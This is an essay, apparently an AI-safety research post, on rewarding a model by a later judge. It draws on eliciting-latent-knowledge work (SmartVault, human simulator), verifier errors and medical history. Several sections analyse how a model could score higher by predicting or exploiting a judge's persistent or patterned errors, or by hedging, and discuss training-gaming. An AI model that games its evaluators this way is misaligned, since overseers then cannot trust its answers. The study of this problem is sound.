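The judge could also get the evidence from the model's answer. In the example, a judge who knows that the prior was 0.5 and reads a stored report of 0.7 can work out that the model's evidence favours the claim by 7 to 3. Nothing else about the evidence matters for the verdict. Srinivasan and colleagues show that if the model reports truthfully and the judge sees and believes the report, the expected verdict equals the model's own probability. But the model can also mislead a judge who believes its report, so their self-resolving market needs further safeguards.

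### Different starting points

Suppose that the judge has all the evidence and reasons correctly, but starts with a probability of 0.3 for the claim instead of 0.5. The model's evidence raises this to 0.5, and the test then leads to a verdict of 0.9 or 0.1. The model's best report is therefore 0.63, the same as for the judge who started at 0.5 and never saw the model's evidence. Showing the judge more of the model's evidence would fix the problem for the judge who never saw it, but not for the one who started at 0.3, who already has it all.

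The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, reason correctly, and have common knowledge of their probabilities for a claim, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A model and a careful judge can still disagree under deferred evaluation, because people normally reach common knowledge by exchanging opinions, and the model answers once and doesn't receive the judge's reply.

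Economists have argued openly about minimum wages for decades, have read each other's papers and know they still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, either they do not all share a prior or some of them reason imperfectly. The model therefore cannot share a prior with every panel the developer might appoint, and its best report will depend on which economists are on the panel.

The panel's prior may be better than the model's. If it reflects experience that the model lacks, the model should treat it as evidence, and p will already have moved towards the panel's view. If a difference remains, the model has found no reason to move p further, but adopting the panel's position would still improve its expected score.

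### Deferring to an imperfect expert

No real panel will meet the conditions of the proof, so a developer might settle for a panel that deserves deference despite its faults. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose testing for deference by asking whether, for any decision you might face, you would rather act on the expert's opinions than on your own. An expert can pass this test while unsure of being an expert, which the reflection principle does not allow.

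They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Total trust means that whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate becomes at least t too. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours under every reasonable scoring rule. That result covers one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to scores for a person's opinions about all quantities together.

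A panel can pass this test and still give the model a reason to depart from the truth. In one example from Dorst and colleagues, you assign a claim a probability of 0.5, and the expert will assign it 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, with an expected Brier loss of 0.025 against your 0.25. But the expert's expected verdict is 0.55, so a model rewarded by this expert has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

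They also describe an "anti-expert", a judge who will give the claim a probability of 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Anyone would do better to ignore this judge, but for a model that gives the claim a probability of 0.5, the expected verdict is also exactly 0.5, so honest answers lose no reward. A developer who chose judges only by whether honest answers lose reward would pick the anti-expert over the good expert.

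Even when a panel of experts deserves deference, its expected verdict can differ from the model's own estimate by enough to change a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the model gives a claim a 0.4 probability of being true. If the claim is true, the panel will find conclusive proof. If it is false, the panel will find nothing and stay at 0.4, because its members overlook that the lack of proof is itself evidence. The panel is never further from the truth than the model, so the model loses nothing by letting it decide any matter that depends on the claim. But the expected verdict is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so a model forecasting the verdict should report that the claim is probably true, even though it believes the claim is probably false.

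The expected verdict can differ from a claim's probability even when the expert has no doubts about their own opinions. Dorst and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations, in which such an expert assigns a claim 100%, 60%, 60% and 0%. The claim is true only in the first two, so its probability is 50%, but the expected verdict is 55%. Someone who learns that the expert is at 60% should be at 50%, yet the expert still meets the standard for total trust on this question.

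Most deference is limited to certain questions. In another of their examples, people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The minister might reasonably trust the panel to analyse employment figures without trusting it to judge whether its favourite survey is sound. The wage question depends on both, so the panel's competence with the figures is not enough to justify deferring to its verdict.

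### Truth as the end of inquiry

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates would ultimately agree. If the judge's verdict were that final opinion, V would equal T by definition, and a model that forecast the judge would be forecasting the truth.

Peirce's view has some appeal for the minimum-wage question because nobody can observe the world without the rise, so it may be unclear what could make an answer true other than the support of a complete investigation. People who think truth is independent of opinion can still accept part of his view, since inquiry often does correct its mistakes. That is also why the small-town scientist is right to take future colleagues seriously.

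A panel that meets in 2037 will meet before inquiry has ended, though. Even if opinion eventually settles on the truth, it can be arbitrarily wrong on a given date and may be no closer to the truth than it was ten years earlier. Peirce's claim is also about what investigators would conclude if they continued for as long as necessary. Actual investigators run out of money, lose records and move on to other questions, and if there is a payment date, they have to stop while they still disagree.

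How the investigators come to agree also matters. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce contrasted scientific inquiry, in which facts constrain what people believe, with beliefs held out of stubbornness, on authority or because people find them agreeable. A panel whose members all trained in one school could all agree by deferring to their teachers. Hanson's chain of historians, in which each generation re-evaluates the last, comes closer to endless inquiry, but its traders still collect their money on particular dates.

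Someone who accepts Peirce's account can keep the earlier formula and reinterpret its terms. T becomes the opinion that inquiry would finally reach, p is the model's probability that this opinion will favour the claim, and m and f are the chances that the 2037 panel departs from that opinion in each direction. If the panel still trusts the flawed survey in 2037 but economists would reject it by 2060, the model's best report for 2037 is as far from the truth on Peirce's account as on any other.

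## The comparison with eliciting latent knowledge

A model can gain by predicting a judge's ruling instead of the truth even when the judge rules straight away. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this failure with human judges in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is their term for what a model has worked out about the world and uses internally, whether or not it says so. They ask how to train a model to report that knowledge when the people who grade its answers cannot see everything it has worked out. A panel of economists grading answers in 2037 would face many of the same difficulties, though waiting removes some of them.

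### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

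Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video would still show the diamond in place, so the system might choose that sequence. But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft unless its calculations reflected the tampering somewhere. Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on owners adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them. They therefore look for a way to extract the information the predictor already has.

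To do this, they add a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody has reliable answers for the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. The developer then hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

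Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this could go wrong by supposing that the predictor and the human graders both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows showing which depend on which, with probabilities for those dependencies. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A grader's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

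One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and gives the matching human value. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree on all easy cases, so they score the same in training. When a person couldn't notice the tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

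The direct translator follows the truthful policy, and the human simulator follows the present-judge policy. The later-judge policy also simulates people, but as they will be in 2037, with whatever evidence they have by then.

### Why a wrong label favours the simulator

Suppose graders label 10,000 videos and in three of them miss tampering that the predictor detected. The direct translator loses marks for answering those three correctly, while the human simulator repeats the graders' mistakes and gets a perfect score. The minimum-wage model that reported its own estimate of 0.1 instead of 0.635 lost reward for the same reason.

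Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example. A developer writes a list of questions, such as what happens if you break a mirror, and trains a language model on the list with answers, but gets one answer wrong. If the model has learned the correct answer, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. Both rules would fit a list without errors equally well.

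Christiano and colleagues concentrate on perfectly labelled lists because they expect developers to find ways of reducing errors. If training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small number of mistakes. They think an error rate well below one in 10,000 is safe if 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, but the safe rate might be one in a billion if it takes a billion examples. They acknowledge that others, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have treated such errors as the central obstacle. Yudkowsky's emphasis seems right for deferred evaluation of questions like the minimum wage, since no panel of economists could guarantee fewer than one error in 10,000 verdicts.

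Paul Christiano had earlier described the problem more generally. A model with what he calls the intended policy answers questions honestly and as well as it can. A model with the instrumental policy gives whatever answer will get a low loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so it is honest only when honesty lowers the loss. If the loss measures agreement with human labels, the instrumental policy is to predict the labels, as the human simulator does. If the developer changes the loss, the instrumental policy changes too. Replacing today's graders with a panel in 2037 therefore gives the model a different judge to predict, but does not make honesty more of a goal in itself.

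Christiano gives a reason besides label errors why a model might learn the instrumental policy. A model that works among people needs to predict them anyway, and it can use the same ability to predict its graders, but it might have to learn something new to put its own knowledge into human terms.

### Three better-informed judges

Christiano and colleagues accept that if cases that fool observers were labelled correctly, those labels would favour the direct translator. They consider three ways to get such labels. All three amount to using a judge who knows more than the person watching the video.

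The simplest approach is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

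Unfortunately, training could produce a more thorough simulator that uses only human concepts but makes the best inferences it can with them, so it would check all hundred weaknesses. It would miss the operator's trick only when the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. The two reporters would again score the same in training. Their answers would differ later if the vault's AI found an attack that no human understands, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unknown property of transistors.

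An economist with access to confidential payroll records would be a judge of this kind. That economist's verdicts would penalise a model that simulates people who have never seen the records, but not one that simulates a well-read economist who has seen them and still trusts the flawed survey.

The next proposal is to improve the judge's scientific understanding with AI assistants, which help people run experiments and develop new theories until those people can understand, carry out and label kinds of tampering that were previously beyond them. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and that methods for supervising them work. Of the three judges they consider, this one is most like the panel of 2037.

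The counterexample in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its loss, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than science needs, even when AI does most of the scientific work. In the paper's example, a model that could both predict how a protein folds and explain why could plausibly take much more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold. The paper seeks a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the unprotected system, so that developers have no strong reason to go without it. Within that limit, even the assisted humans may know less than the predictor. A reporter that simulates those humans would then pass every test they could label but still miss tampering they could not understand.

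A later judge has an advantage here, because it can use ten years of economics research that the developer in 2027 does not have to fund. By 2037, economists may have learned everything that the 2027 model knew about labour markets in general. But the AI systems in use by then will probably know more, and the panel may be no better able to judge them than today's economists are to judge today's models.

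The last proposal avoids the slow work of science by having people adopt the best available model of the world. A search picks the changes to their beliefs that let them predict the videos best. In principle, they would then know as much as anyone could learn with the same amount of computation.

This fails if the best model doesn't include concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video extremely well without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model and our usual way of thinking divide up the world differently. They compare it to aliens giving us the computer code that runs our universe. After studying the code for a few years, we might find ourselves in it, and the right match between its parts and everyday objects might be obvious once we saw it. But Christiano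 and colleagues cannot describe a general way to check such a match, so they still face the original problem of choosing the right reporter.

The economists could have a similar problem. A forecasting system in 2037 might predict youth employment in every city very accurately, but contain nothing that corresponds to jobs lost because of the minimum wage. The panel would then still need its old theories and surveys to reach a verdict.

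### How well the comparison fits a later judge

The comparison fits best when the model has information that the judge will never get. If a thief swaps a diamond for a fake that nobody ever examines, a judge in 2037 will believe it is real, just as the owner does today.

Often, though, the truth may be discovered later. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. Suppose the predictor is certain that the diamond is gone, and that the owner will rule it safe unless such a clue appears before the ruling. The table shows the best report of the probability that the diamond is safe, and the extra expected Brier loss of the direct translator, which reports 0, and of a simulator of today's owner, which reports 1.

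| Chance that the owner finds out | Best report | Extra loss of the direct translator | Extra loss of simulating today's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the owner is more likely than not to find out the truth, the direct translator scores better than a reporter that repeats what the owner believes today. A reporter that predicts what the owner will later believe still scores better than the direct translator, unless the owner is certain to find out.

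In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), Christiano examines judges who get new observations. One idea is to install extra cameras or seismographs that the predictor does not have to predict, and show their readings to people before they label the video. Christiano worries that the reporter will learn to predict these readings too, and then simulate a person who has seen them all. This might take little more computation than simulating a person who has seen only the video.

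Another idea is to run experiments afterwards, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is really empty. But if the vault's AI has tampered thoroughly enough, there may be no experiment that reveals it. In Christiano's extreme case, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with imitations. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce a cracking sound and a yolk.

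These objections are weaker for the minimum-wage question. A model that only answers a question about wages has little opportunity to tamper with payroll records, so new records will usually reflect what happened. Predicting those records also requires knowing a lot about what happened. To forecast a payroll audit, for example, the model has to estimate how many young people were employed. Forecasting the verdict therefore requires much of the same work as answering honestly. The two answers differ only because forecasting the verdict also requires an estimate of how the panel will interpret the audit.

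Future opinion is also harder to simulate than present opinion. Today's graders have already supplied thousands of labels, and a model can learn from the many things people like them have written, but in 2027 there are no labels from the economists of 2037. Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI system to predict in detail what people in the distant future will think. If the model cannot predict which way the panel's views will move, it has less reason to depart from its own estimate.

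However, even a rough forecast of the judge can be enough to make the model depart from the truth. In the survey example, the model only needed to expect that the survey would probably mislead the panel, not to know what the panel's members would read or how they would argue. A persistent error is one of the easier things to predict about a future judge, because the model can observe it in people today.

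The minimum-wage question also differs from the diamond question in what latent knowledge the model is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain questions that have a clear answer for anyone who understands the situation, and to facts that the model uses in its other work. The predictor has to keep track of the diamond to predict the video correctly, but a model could predict employment figures from past trends without working out what they would have been had the wage not risen. It would then have little latent knowledge of the wage rise's effect, and a direct translator could offer only a poorly informed estimate.

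Christiano and colleagues also rely on later judges, but to settle hard questions about what people want. In their rough plan for guiding a powerful AI system, people leave these questions to slightly later versions of themselves, who can leave them to still later versions. At each step, people decide whom to trust using the AI's honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the later person is safe and has eaten. Their plan therefore needs honest answers before people can safely defer to anyone, whereas deferred evaluation is meant to produce honest answers by deferring to a later judge.

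### Worst cases and the optimists' reply

Christiano and colleagues claim that training could plausibly produce a human simulator, not that it probably will. They test proposals through a game in which a builder suggests a method for training the reporter and a breaker looks for a situation in which the method would fail. One plausible situation defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely to arise. They set this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that any method could meet this standard.

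A developer considering deferred evaluation also needs to know how likely each failure is. The limit on extra computation matters too, because a developer willing to use much more computation than the unprotected system needs might be able to give the judge enough scientific help to keep up with the predictor. The counterexample based on limited computation would not rule that out.

According to Christiano, many of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect honesty to generalise, so that a model trained on questions people can answer will also answer the rest honestly. The argument is that the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look up the result and put it into words. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning and run it for each question. If training tends to find simpler or faster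 solutions, it should favour the translator when the two score equally well.

Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but reply that translation may not stay simple. The simulator's size depends on how complicated the human picture of the world is, while the translator's size depends on how much the predictor's picture differs from the human one.

They illustrate this with a world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. People in this world see only the number of living cells in large blocks, and recognise an object by its size and movement. The simulator needs only a description of how each kind of object behaves, but the translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects were large enough, the translator could be more complicated than the simulator.

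A language model that learned about minimum wages by reading economists probably stores much of what it knows in concepts close to theirs, which should make that knowledge easy to translate. But the model can also simulate economists easily. The optimists' argument also applies only when the two policies earn equal reward, and on the minimum-wage question they don't, because forecasting the panel's errors earns extra reward. A preference for simple solutions would have to be strong enough to outweigh that difference.

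Other optimists accept that honesty may not generalise to very capable systems. They hope that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise by breaking tasks into parts they understand, will help solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. A later judge could also benefit, since the panel of 2037 might have trustworthy AI assistants even if the model it judges was never trustworthy.

### What has happened since

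In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. The prizes went to proposals that survived every counterexample the centre had listed, but it then found a new counterexample to each main type of proposal. Most proposals tried to penalise the human simulator during training. Some new counterexamples needed extra pessimistic assumptions, so the winning ideas may have made dishonesty harder for the reporter without ruling it out.

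Later that year, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a different approach to telling whether a predicted diamond really remains in the vault or only appears to. The centre hoped to understand why a model normally gets a good result, and then to flag cases where the reason is different, such as tampering. By 2024, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the centre had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report.

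Anomaly detection has since become a lower priority too. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking only for himself, writes that he cannot explain how the method would work and suspects that none of his colleagues can either. The centre now focuses on estimating a model's behaviour from its internal structure, without relying on tests of its outputs. The researcher favours AI that defers to its user's future self on hard questions. He warns that the AI must not gain by influencing the user's eventual judgement, and considers preventing this a technical problem that the centre has neglected.

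Christiano returned to the centre as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he discusses training-gaming, in which a model does whatever it expects training to reinforce. This extends the instrumental policy from answers to behaviour in general. He thinks training-gaming may emerge in very capable models however developers train them. He also thinks evidence from the past few years has made it look more likely that penalties teach models to avoid being caught.

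Christiano still gives only a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. One reader objected that today's systems already fail to do what people intend, so it makes little sense to say existing methods will keep working. He replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. By that standard, a method could still count as working even if models sometimes told their judges what the judges wanted to hear.

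Christiano hopes that a detailed explanation of how a model produces good answers in training will reveal when it would stop doing so, for instance if it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. With such an explanation, the developer in the minimum-wage case might learn, without waiting until 2037, whether the model had estimated the number of jobs lost or predicted the economists' opinion. Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

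## Which questions tell a truthful model from one that models the judge

Until a developer can explain how a model produces its answers, those answers are the main evidence of which policy it follows. They help only on questions where the policies give different answers. With a later judge, there are three policies to compare: the truthful policy; the present-judge policy, which repeats economists' 2027 opinion; and the later-judge policy, which forecasts the panel's 2037 verdict.

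Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the model knows the right answer, the judge's opinion today and the judge's eventual verdict. Each policy's reward then depends only on whether the judge is right today and whether the judge is right later.

| Judge today | Judge later | Truthful policy | Present-judge policy | Later-judge policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
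| Wrong | Right | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Rewarded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Right | Wrong | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | Rewarded |

If the judge is right both now and later, the truthful, present-judge and later-judge policies all give the same answer and earn the same reward. If the judge corrects a mistake, only the present-judge policy misses the reward. If the mistake persists, only the truthful policy misses it. If the judge abandons a correct opinion, or replaces one mistake with another on a question with more than two possible answers, only the later-judge policy earns the reward.

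This sorting and the arithmetic based on it are original analysis, not a published result. The closest published argument, by Christiano and colleagues, is that better-informed labels rule out one simulator but still allow a better one.

### Two changes of medical opinion

Doctors in the early twentieth century blamed ulcers on stress and diet, and later on stomach acid. According to the CDC's timeline *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment*, the Australian physicians Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked ulcers to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982, but the medical community was slow to accept the link. In February 1994, a conference at the US National Institutes of Health found a strong association between the two and recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

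Suppose someone had asked a model in 1982 whether a bacterium causes most ulcers, and the model knew that it does. If the 1994 conference were the judge, it would have rewarded "yes" and not the usual medical opinion of 1982. A panel of ordinary specialists judging in 1984 would probably not have rewarded "yes".

The choice of judge matters as much as the date. The CDC reports that in 1995, a year after the conference, only 5% of ulcer patients received antibiotics, while about 75% still took mainly drugs that reduce stomach acid. Nearly 90% of people with ulcers blamed stress or worry, so a jury of patients in 1995 would have rewarded the model for repeating that mistake. The conference's verdict was also provisional. The archived copy of NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) opens with a notice that some of it is likely to be out of date, "and at worst simply wrong".

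Some expert opinion about scurvy moved away from the truth. Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, describes how the Royal Navy adopted lemon and lime juice in the late eighteenth century and saw far fewer cases, though nobody knew why the juice worked. Belief in lime juice declined over the nineteenth century, partly because boiling and storage often destroyed much of its vitamin C. Crews that drank it still fell ill, and doctors looked for other causes. Steamships and better diets also made scurvy rarer, which made it harder to see what the juice contributed.

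By 1900, some experts blamed scurvy on a poison in badly preserved meat. *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical article from May 1900, reports the evidence for this theory. Two polar explorers had stayed healthy on fresh walrus and bear meat without vegetables, while the crews of two Arctic ships had suffered badly from scurvy despite daily lime juice. In an experiment, monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin stayed well, but those given meat from a tin opened days earlier developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the stale meat with an apple or banana every day and also fell ill, though less severely.

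These experts had more evidence than experts a century earlier, and much of it was accurate. Fresh meat does prevent scurvy, because it contains some vitamin C. But they lacked the idea of a vitamin, and the chemist Albert Szent-Györgyi did not extract vitamin C until 1928–1931, according to *Scurvy*, a medical review. A model that said in 1800 that citrus juice prevents scurvy would have been right, and the navy would have agreed. A panel in 1900 could still have denied it the reward, depending on who sat on the panel. *The Lime-Juice Ration* also quotes a textbook that still recommended fresh vegetables and fruit, and says that the monkey experiments did not settle the matter.

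### A thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the model knows the right answer to all of them. For 800 questions, the judge is right both today and later. For 150, the judge is wrong today but right later, and for the other 50, the judge is wrong both times. Rewarded accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the later verdict.

| Policy | Matches on the 800 | Matches on the 150 | Matches on the 50 | Rewarded accuracy | True answers |
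|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 800 | 150 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Present-judge | 800 | 0 | 50 | 85% | 80% |
| Later-judge | 800 | 150 | 50 | 100% | 95% |

The present-judge policy gets 80% of the answers right but is rewarded for 85%, because the later judge still makes 50 of the same mistakes. The developer sees only rewarded accuracy, and the model that scores highest on it gives 50 false answers.

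The next table keeps today's 200 mistakes and varies how many of them the later judge corrects.

| Mistakes corrected | Truthful | Present-judge | Later-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 150 | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| 190 | 99% | 81% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Each additional mistake the judge corrects raises the truthful policy's score and lowers the present-judge policy's score by the same amount. The truthful policy scores higher once the judge corrects more than half of today's mistakes, so a judge who learns only a little still rewards repeating today's opinion more than telling the truth.

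The later judge may also make new mistakes. Suppose it corrects 150 of today's mistakes but switches to a wrong answer on 30 of the 800 questions it gets right today. The truthful policy's score falls to 92% and the present-judge policy's to 82%. The gap is still 10 points because new mistakes lower both scores equally. In general, the truthful policy leads the present-judge policy by the share of questions on which the judge corrects its mistake minus the share on which its mistake persists. It trails the later-judge policy by the later judge's error rate, which includes both old and new mistakes.

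A perfect forecast of the judge's verdict scores at least as well as the truth, however much the judge learns, because the judge's error rate can't be negative. The two tie if the judge makes no errors. Testing a model against a judge who knows more can show that it isn't just repeating today's opinion, but a model that passes may be truthful or may be good at predicting the judge.

The training record also doesn't show which questions the judge still gets wrong, just as more verdicts would not reveal the panel's error rate. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and may also accept some incorrect ones. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models using automatic checks.) They prove that any alarm based on the training record would go off equally often whether or not the checker had accepted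 errors. They also prove that no correction to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing any correct answers.

With a later judge, the developer can learn a little more by comparing today's opinions with the later verdicts. In the original example, this comparison reveals the 150 questions on which the judge's opinion changed. It doesn't distinguish the 50 persistent errors from the 800 questions on which the judge was right all along. It also doesn't show whether a change of opinion was an improvement, as with ulcers, or a step backwards, as with scurvy.

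### What could still favour the truth

The later-judge policy earns 100% only if the model can predict which mistakes will persist. Suppose it can identify the truth and the judge's current opinion, but not which of the 200 mistakes the judge will correct. Each mistake has a 75% chance of correction, so the true answer is always the best yes-or-no forecast of the judge's later opinion. The later-judge policy then gives the same answers as the truthful policy and earns the same 95%.

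If the model has to state probabilities, it still gains a little by hedging. On each of the 200 questions, it minimizes its expected Brier loss by giving the true answer a probability of 0.75. That loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for full confidence in the truth. Averaged over all 1,000 questions, hedging lowers the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.0375.

A model can often foresee a correction only by knowing the truth. In 1982, the best reason to expect doctors to change their minds about ulcers was the evidence that a bacterium caused the disease. A forecaster who knew only what doctors believed and whom they respected would have had little reason to predict the change. A model that follows the later-judge policy well may therefore have to work out the truth, then adjust its answer for the judge.

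Christiano and colleagues write that they would be happy to show that honesty was merely a useful step, so that the best-scoring reporter had to contain a direct translator somewhere inside it, even if its answers weren't truthful. They think this would solve the hardest part of the problem, because other methods might then be able to extract the honest answer.

New mistakes are even harder to foresee. In 1800, someone who knew that citrus juice prevents scurvy would have had little reason to predict that boiling, steamships and tinned meat would turn some experts against it. If a model can't foresee such a change, its forecast of the judge will be wrong too, so the truthful policy does no worse.

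Forecasting opinion may also take more computation than stating known facts, which is part of the optimists' case for honesty. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for the computation it uses, including any of the predictor's computation that it has to wait for. An honest reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber took it, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor has also computed whether the owner will see any sign of the theft.

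Predicting a judge who rules ten years later should be even harder, and the possible gain over answering truthfully shrinks as the judge improves. If the judge makes 50 persistent errors in 1,000 questions, a model that predicts the judge perfectly scores 5 percentage points higher than a truthful one. That advantage falls to 0.1 points if the judge makes only one such error, and even a small penalty on computation could outweigh it.

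A judge's opinion is sometimes easier to predict than the truth. In a counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, a competent robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the model may not yet have predicted whether the theft will happen, but it has already predicted that the owner will think the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can use that prediction to answer "safe" without working out whether the diamond will be stolen.

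To estimate how many young people would have had jobs without the minimum-wage rise, the model has to compare regions, employers and trends, and may still be unsure. Predicting that the panel will follow its usual survey may take almost no work, and even less if the model already predicts people in its other work. A penalty on computation would then favour predicting the panel over working out the truth.

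A model may also fail to learn to exploit a checker's persistent errors if they are rare or irregular. Egashira and colleagues tested many short phrases as triggers that made a checker accept wrong answers. When a phrase was rare at first and tended to appear alongside bad arithmetic, the model used it less as training went on, so the checker's error did no harm. When such a phrase was common at first, performance collapsed. Gupta and Joshi add that in the same experiments the models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

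These results are somewhat encouraging for questions on which a panel makes isolated, unrelated mistakes, but less so where its mistakes match things economists often write, because a language model will have learned to produce those from the start.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A model doesn't need to predict each mistake separately if many of them have a common cause. Suppose that 60 of the 200 mistaken opinions rest on the panel's favourite survey, and that the panel keeps 45 of these but only five of the other 140. The totals are still 150 corrections and 50 persistent errors.

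The model can now repeat today's opinion when a question depends on the survey and tell the truth otherwise. It matches 45 verdicts on the survey questions, 135 on the other disputed questions and all 800 on the rest, for a rewarded accuracy of 98%. The truthful policy still scores 95%. By using one fact about the panel, the model has gained three of the five points available from a perfect forecast, while the share of its answers that are true has dropped from 100% to 94%.

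Political ideology could provide a similar rule. If most of the panel's members distrust market regulation, they may consistently demand stronger evidence for its benefits than for its costs. The model could then score better by leaning against regulation on every question about it, without knowing which studies will appear before 2037.

A checker whose errors all go in one direction can harm training more than one that makes more errors in both directions. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. The models improved for a while and then stalled. The researchers then made the checker accept errors on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided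 reward systematically pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Deference also makes a panel easier to predict, because the model can forecast many verdicts from the views of a few people. Armston-Sheret gives an example from the planning of Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–1904. The organisers ruled out salt meat as too dangerous on the advice of the explorer Fridtjof Nansen and the surgeon Joseph Lister, then president of the Royal Society. Lister had recently read the Society a paper arguing that badly preserved meat caused scurvy, which may have influenced his view. Someone who knew how much the organisers respected these two men could have predicted the decision while knowing nothing about scurvy.

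Research fashions are harder to forecast over a decade, but a model may detect that a method is spreading quickly among younger researchers before anyone has established whether it works. If those researchers will sit on the panel, the model can predict that the panel will trust the method.

Some patterns in judging don't depend on the judge's opinions about the subject. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines how people rate the faithfulness of a whole text. A strict rule would fail a text for a single unfaithful sentence, but on four datasets people's overall ratings behaved more like the average of the sentence ratings than like the lowest one. Five AI judges supplied the sentence ratings. The average fitted better for all five judges on two of the datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Manual review found real errors in texts that people had approved. A panel with this habit might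 approve a long report on minimum wages that contains one false claim among many true ones. A model could learn to exploit this habit without knowing anything about the panel's views on economics.

More time and better data should correct some of these errors. For example, a new payroll dataset may reveal that a flawed survey misled the panel. But the panel may keep its habit of averaging over sentences, because new wage data gives it no reason to notice that habit. The errors that are easiest to predict may therefore be among the least likely to disappear while the developer waits.

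### Questions no judge can settle

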